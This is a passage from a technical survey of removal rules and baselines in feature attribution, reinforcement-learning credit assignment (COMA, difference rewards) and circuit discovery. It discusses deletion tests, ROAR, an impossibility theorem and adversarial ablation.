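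Ai and colleagues instead apply the Shapley value to lists of suggestions, such as four programs that might solve a problem. The value of a list is the value of its best item, so order doesn't matter, and removing an item leaves a shorter list with no gap to fill. If three suggestions have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, their credits are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. If two of four programs work, each of those two gets half of the reward and the other two get nothing.

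With this method, at least one of four programs worked on 51.0% of a set of programming problems, compared with 46.5% for GRPO and 41.8% when the best suggestion got all the credit. The free constant has no effect here either, because Ai and colleagues multiply each credit by the number of suggestions and subtract the average reward, which cancels any constant added to every rating.

### Default actions and averages over a policy

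When several agents share a reward, each one needs to know what its own action contributed. Difference rewards answer this by replacing the agent's action with a default action:

D = r(state, all actions) − r(state, the same actions with the agent's replaced by the default).

The default action is a baseline, like those used for input features, and is just as hard to choose. Doing nothing could be the worst option available to a unit under attack, so it is not always a neutral default. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past experience, much as expected gradients draws its baselines from the training data. If every agent gets a Shapley value based on default actions, the credits add up to the team's reward minus the reward it would get if every agent took the default.

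Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid choosing a default. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a critic to estimate Q, the total future reward for a state and a combination of actions. It then compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions the agent might have taken:

credit = Q(state, all actions) − Σ π(u) × Q(state, the same actions with the agent's replaced by u).

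Here π(u) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses u. The replacement depends on what the agent has observed, but not on what the other agents did at that moment. This is close to the ideal that Cao and colleagues describe for text. That ideal is easier to achieve with agents, because they act at the same time and no agent's action has to fit an existing continuation.

### Why a baseline can drop out of training

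Suppose an agent either helps a teammate or waits. The team earns 10 if the agent helps and 6 if the agent waits. If the agent helps with probability p, the expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, whose gradient with respect to p is 4.

A policy-gradient method estimates this number from sampled actions. It multiplies the credit for the chosen action by the gradient of that action's log-probability, which is 1/p for helping and −1/(1 − p) for waiting. At p = ½ these are 2 and −2. The table shows the effect of subtracting different baselines from the reward.

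| Baseline | Credit for helping | Credit for waiting | Estimate after helping | Estimate after waiting | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 20 | −12 | 4 | 256 |
| Default action "wait" (6) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Default action "help" (10) | 0 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Average over the policy (8) | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average estimate is always 4. In general, a baseline b that ignores the agent's action contributes

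Σ π(u) × ∇log π(u) × b = b × Σ ∇π(u) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it, the baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action. A poor choice can still slow learning badly. A baseline of 100 would give estimates of −180 and 188, which also average 4 but have a variance of 33,856.

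Foerster and colleagues tested this on combat scenarios from the computer game StarCraft, comparing COMA with a version that subtracted the average value of the state, ignoring what the other agents had done. With accurate critics, both baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged. COMA still won more often in all four scenarios. With five marines on each side, for example, it won 81% of games, compared with 71% for the other version. This is probably because COMA's gradient estimates had lower variance, though errors in the learned critics may also contribute.

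The baseline doesn't have to be accurate. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a learned model of the reward and points out that errors in this model add no bias as long as the model is used only for the baseline. COMA is less protected from bias because errors in its critic also affect the estimated value of the action taken.

However, the baseline must not depend on the action, even through the action's later effects. Castellini and colleagues subtract an average over the agent's policy from the reward at each step, then add up the differences over all future steps. Their proof treats the total subtracted as independent of the current action, but the action can change which states follow. Suppose one door leads to a room where every action earns 10, and another to a room where every action earns 0. In both rooms, the reward minus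 its average is 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better door. COMA avoids this problem because its Q already includes future rewards, and COMA subtracts the average only in the current state.

SCAR's blanks aren't a baseline of this kind either. The score for B with A blanked out depends on B, so replacing A with something other than a blank can change which second sentence the model learns to write.

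The baseline does not cancel in interpretability, because an attribution method reports the credits for a single input, whereas a policy-gradient method averages over many actions and then discards the credits. Integrated gradients explains the difference f(x) − f(x′), which includes the baseline x′. The baseline would also matter to someone who wanted to know what the action of the agent that waited contributed. In the table, that contribution is 6, 0, −4 or −2 depending on the baseline, although all four baselines train the agent in the same direction on average.

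## Testing whether a removal rule is a good one

In reinforcement learning, researchers can compare baselines by training with each one and measuring the resulting reward. Attribution has no such outcome to measure, because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. Instead, researchers usually remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the model performs, but this test also needs a removal rule.

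### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion score measures how quickly a model's performance drops as a researcher removes features from most to least important. An insertion score, in Covert and colleagues' version, measures how well the model maintains its performance when the researcher removes the least important features first.

These scores favour explanations that share their removal rule. Suppose a model outputs x1 + 0.6·x3, where x2 is an exact copy of x1 and x3 is independent of both. Each feature is 1 or −1 equally often, and the input is (1,1,1). Removing x1 by independent resampling lowers the output by 1 on average, and removing x3 lowers it by 0.6, so x1 ranks first. Under conditional resampling, x2 determines the value of x1, so removing x1 changes nothing and x3 ranks first. A deletion test that removes the top-ranked feature therefore gives the first ranking a higher score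 if it uses independent resampling (1 against 0.6), and the second a higher score if it uses conditional resampling (0.6 against 0).

Covert and colleagues measured this effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using 25 of their combinations of removal rules and summaries. They scored each combination by the network's average error on 100 digits as they removed pixels, and they tried three ways of filling the gaps. The table gives the deletion scores for Shapley values, where higher is better.

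| Rule behind the explanation | Test uses zeros | Test uses a surrogate | Test uses a model trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Independent resampling | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The ranking reverses completely between the first two tests. Explanations based on zeros score more than twice as high as those based on a surrogate when the test uses zeros, but only about a seventh as high when the test uses a surrogate. The model trained with gaps doesn't copy any explanation's removal rule, but it isn't neutral, because both it and the surrogate approximate conditional resampling. Covert and colleagues say that testing with this model measures how much information the chosen pixels contain, not how faithfully the explanation describes the original network.

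An explanation can use the same removal rule as the test and still score poorly. When the researchers used the surrogate to remove one pixel at a time, the explanations scored only 0.43 on the surrogate's own test, probably because neighbouring pixels reveal almost any single missing one. Deletion scores can therefore still help to compare summaries under a fixed rule, though they may favour the Shapley value, since both are computed from sets of every size.

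### Removing features and retraining

The replacement can also disrupt a model's predictions, as black patches do. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduces remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to control for this. They use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with the mean colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new networks indicates a better ranking.

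Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar replacement pixels rather than from lost information.

A simulation shows how testing a ranking without retraining can mislead. Only 4 of 16 features were informative, and the worst possible ranking put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all the useless features were gone.

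On three photo datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients with a black baseline did no better than a random ranking. Averaging either method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image didn't help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. In the copied-feature example, a retrained model could switch to x2, so ROAR would count a correct explanation of the original program as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend removing several shares of the input. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the removed features.

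*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a fall in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the correct label always equals x1, and x2 is an unrelated coin flip. Some models rely on x1 and others on x2. If an explanation correctly names the feature each model uses, ROAR removes x1 only for the models that rely on it. A fake explanation that names x1 for every model would get a better ROAR score, although it contains no information about any of the models.

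Song and colleagues found something similar with real images. Blurring attribution maps before using them to remove pixels improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it makes the removed pixels clump together, and removing a clump takes away more of the picture's structure. On bird photographs, retrained networks were right 71% of the time when a random half of the pixels was missing, but only 28% when the missing half formed a rectangle. Clumping may also partly explain why the two squared variants did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these seemed to remove whole objects.

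### Outputs that the model never learned

Hooker and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because such inputs make the cause of a drop in accuracy unclear. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak. They point out that when a researcher replaces some features and a single trained model's output changes, the replacement is obviously the cause.

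Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on an input unlike anything in training also depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. They call explanations based on such outputs "socially misaligned".

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token gives the model an input that never occurred in this training. Suppose the model gives "great" a 95% chance of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 50%, "great" gets a score of 0.45. If different starting weights had led it to give the mask token 90%, the score would have been 0.05, even though the model would have learned the same thing about "great".

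Their remedy is a form of masked training in which each batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. In BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the four replacement rules tested. Retraining therefore makes the choice of rule matter less, but the explanation then describes the retrained model.

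In ordinary models, replacing removed words with mask tokens preserved accuracy well, while replacing them with likely words from a language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best rule. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar an input is to the model. But a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by providing evidence for a different answer, an effect called spoofing, so the comparison is weak evidence that generated text is more off-distribution than text full of mask tokens.

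Masked training also changed the scores of the explanations. Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the selected words, so lower is better. For the sentence pairs, a search for the best-scoring words reached −1.65 points on ordinary models, which were more confident with a few words than with the whole text. On models with masked training, the same search got no lower than 14.16. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1, so an explanation can score better because the test uses inputs unfamiliar to the model.

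### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) judges attributions by whether they help people answer specific questions. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chances. A hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about what the model does when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

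The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so do Shapley values with a fixed baseline or independent resampling.

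The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, or at least some of the baselines, lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model can be flexible enough to behave in any way inside that range and follow almost any pattern of straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on any procedure that answers a yes/no question about the model from the attribution alone. Its worst-case chances of being right when the answer is "yes" and when the answer is "no" add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with a chance of 0.5 in each case.

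A model with a single feature shows why. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0, so completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). Each model below consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5, and the second line continues beyond x = 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
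| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but respond to a higher x in three different ways. Models A and D are identical around the input but have different attributions because they differ near the baseline. So a positive score doesn't mean increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero score doesn't mean the feature has no effect.

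Conditional resampling isn't linear in this sense when features are correlated, since it gives credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is a copy of one the model uses. But it doesn't avoid the problem, because with only one feature there is nothing to condition on, and it gives the same scores as independent resampling.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, using each method to judge whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

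The questions themselves are still answerable, because a researcher can change the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the input. To find out whether it ever changes by ε within a distance δ, the researcher can try n random values in that range. The chance of detecting such a change is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L is 1, the range is 0.05 and the change is 0.01, five runs of the model give a chance of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Attributions remain a valid way to divide f(x) − f(x′). Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then look for a method that addresses it directly.

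Even when the question is about removal, a better removal rule can't fix every mismatch between an explanation and the model. In the two-feature model from the first section, the zero rule gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5 on the input (1,1). Read as a sum, these scores predict an output of 0.5 after one feature is removed, but the actual output is 0. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can give every complex model a simple explanation that matches its output for every set of kept features. The proof doesn't depend on how the features are removed.

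### Robustness to small changes

Another possible test is whether attributions stay stable when the input or the model changes slightly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive upper limits on how far they can move. For Shapley values with d features, changing the input from x to x′ moves the list of scores by at most

2√d × g × (distance between x and x′).

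Under a fixed baseline or independent resampling, g is L, the same limit on the model's rate of change as before. Under conditional resampling, g is L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M limits how fast the distribution of the removed features changes as the kept features change. The extra term is needed because changing the kept features also changes which replacements are likely to be drawn.

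Suppose two features are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and L and B are both 1. Then g under conditional resampling is 1 if the features are uncorrelated, 4.1 if their correlation is 0.9, and 11 if it is 0.99. It grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

When the model changes, conditional resampling has the advantage instead. The scores move by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the old and new models' outputs. Conditional resampling counts only differences on inputs that the data can contain, while a fixed baseline or independent resampling counts differences on any input.

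In the copied-feature example, the formulas x1 and 11·x1 − 10·x2 agree on all real inputs, so their conditional scores must be identical. On the impossible input (1,−1), they give 1 and 21, so the limit on the distance between their scores under independent resampling is 2√2 × 20, or about 57. The actual scores, (1, 0) and (11, −10), are about 14 apart. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often much too loose, and they assume the conditional distribution is known exactly.

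Stability under model changes is useful to an auditor. Developers can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and such changes don't affect conditional resampling. But this stability doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model calculates its output. A method that gives every feature a score of 0 is also perfectly stable, but it is uninformative. Stability is therefore a reason to prefer one removal rule over another only when both answer the user's question.

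### Searches that exploit the rule

A search can exploit a removal rule's weaknesses even if nobody intends it to. Circuit discovery is especially vulnerable because an algorithm selects which parts of the network to keep, often by directly optimizing a faithfulness score. A network with 40 components has about a trillion possible circuits, and some may reproduce the right output for the wrong reasons.

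Suppose that on the test prompts, three heads add 4, 3 and −4 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 3. A search keeps only the head that adds 3 and sets the other two to zero. The total is still 3, so the circuit looks perfect, although each discarded head has a larger effect than the one kept.

| Discarded heads set to zero | Total |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |
| Only the head that adds 4 | −1 |
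| Only the head that adds −4 | 7 |

Researchers who work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, have seen this happen in language models. They warn that when a search can zero or average many nodes in a very large graph, it can produce almost any result with very few nodes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) raises a related concern about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which trains networks with most weights set to zero and then prunes them to find small circuits. The 2026 study reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match what the networks compute.

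The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the ablations. The researcher decides which nodes to keep, and the adversary uses gradient ascent to find the subset of the other nodes whose ablation raises the loss most. In the table, the adversary would ablate only the head that adds 4, and the circuit would fail. A weaker version ablates random subsets of the discarded nodes.

The adversary needs restrictions, because otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 100 unimportant nodes each add 0.1 or −0.1 at random on every input. Together they usually change the total by about 1. An adversary that could choose separately for each input would ablate only the nodes that were positive on that input, which would lower the total by about 5. The proposal therefore requires the adversary to ablate the same nodes for every input in a batch. This strategy no longer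 works then, because a node that is positive on one input is often negative on the next.

This test is closer to what a researcher claims when proposing a circuit, which is that the other nodes don't matter. But the adversary chooses only which nodes to ablate, not what replaces them. In the earlier example from causal scrubbing, module M3 takes over when M2 is set to its mean. If a researcher wrongly believed that the circuit was M1 and M3, the adversary could only set M2 to its mean or leave it alone. Neither does much harm, so the false circuit would pass, although resampling M2 would expose it.

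### Models with a known mechanism

A more direct test is to build a model whose mechanism is known and check whether a method finds it. Planted pathways are one example, and the network with a known circuit in the *MIB* benchmark is another. The choice of ablation made much less difference in that network than the choice of removal rule makes to deletion scores.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests a method that replaces parts of a network with learned features instead of constants or resampled values. Cross-layer transcoders learn features that imitate a network's MLP blocks and can write directly to several later layers. The study used a small network that calculates logical functions in known steps. When the network used an intermediate result to reach the answer, the transcoder could skip that step and link the inputs directly to the answer.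 Its outputs still matched the network's, so comparing outputs alone would not have revealed the mistake.

People can disagree about the correct attribution even when they know the mechanism. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods for giving credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise. Suppose the outcome y and the noise n are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The model receives x1 = y + n and x2 = n, and calculates x1 − x2, which always equals y. On its own, x2 gives no information about y.

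When y is 1 and n is −1, the input is (0,−1). Independent resampling gives x2 all the credit, because x1 is already at its average of 0. Conditional resampling gives each feature half. A deletion test that replaces features with their means would also score an explanation higher for ranking x2 first, since replacing x2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* treats the credit for x2 as an error. But the program does use x2, and someone who knew only that x1 was 0 couldn't tell whether y was 1 or −1. The credit is wrong only if the question is which features are individually associated with the outcome. So even if we know exactly how the data arose and how the model works, we can't mark an attribution right or wrong unless the benchmark states which question the attribution should answer.
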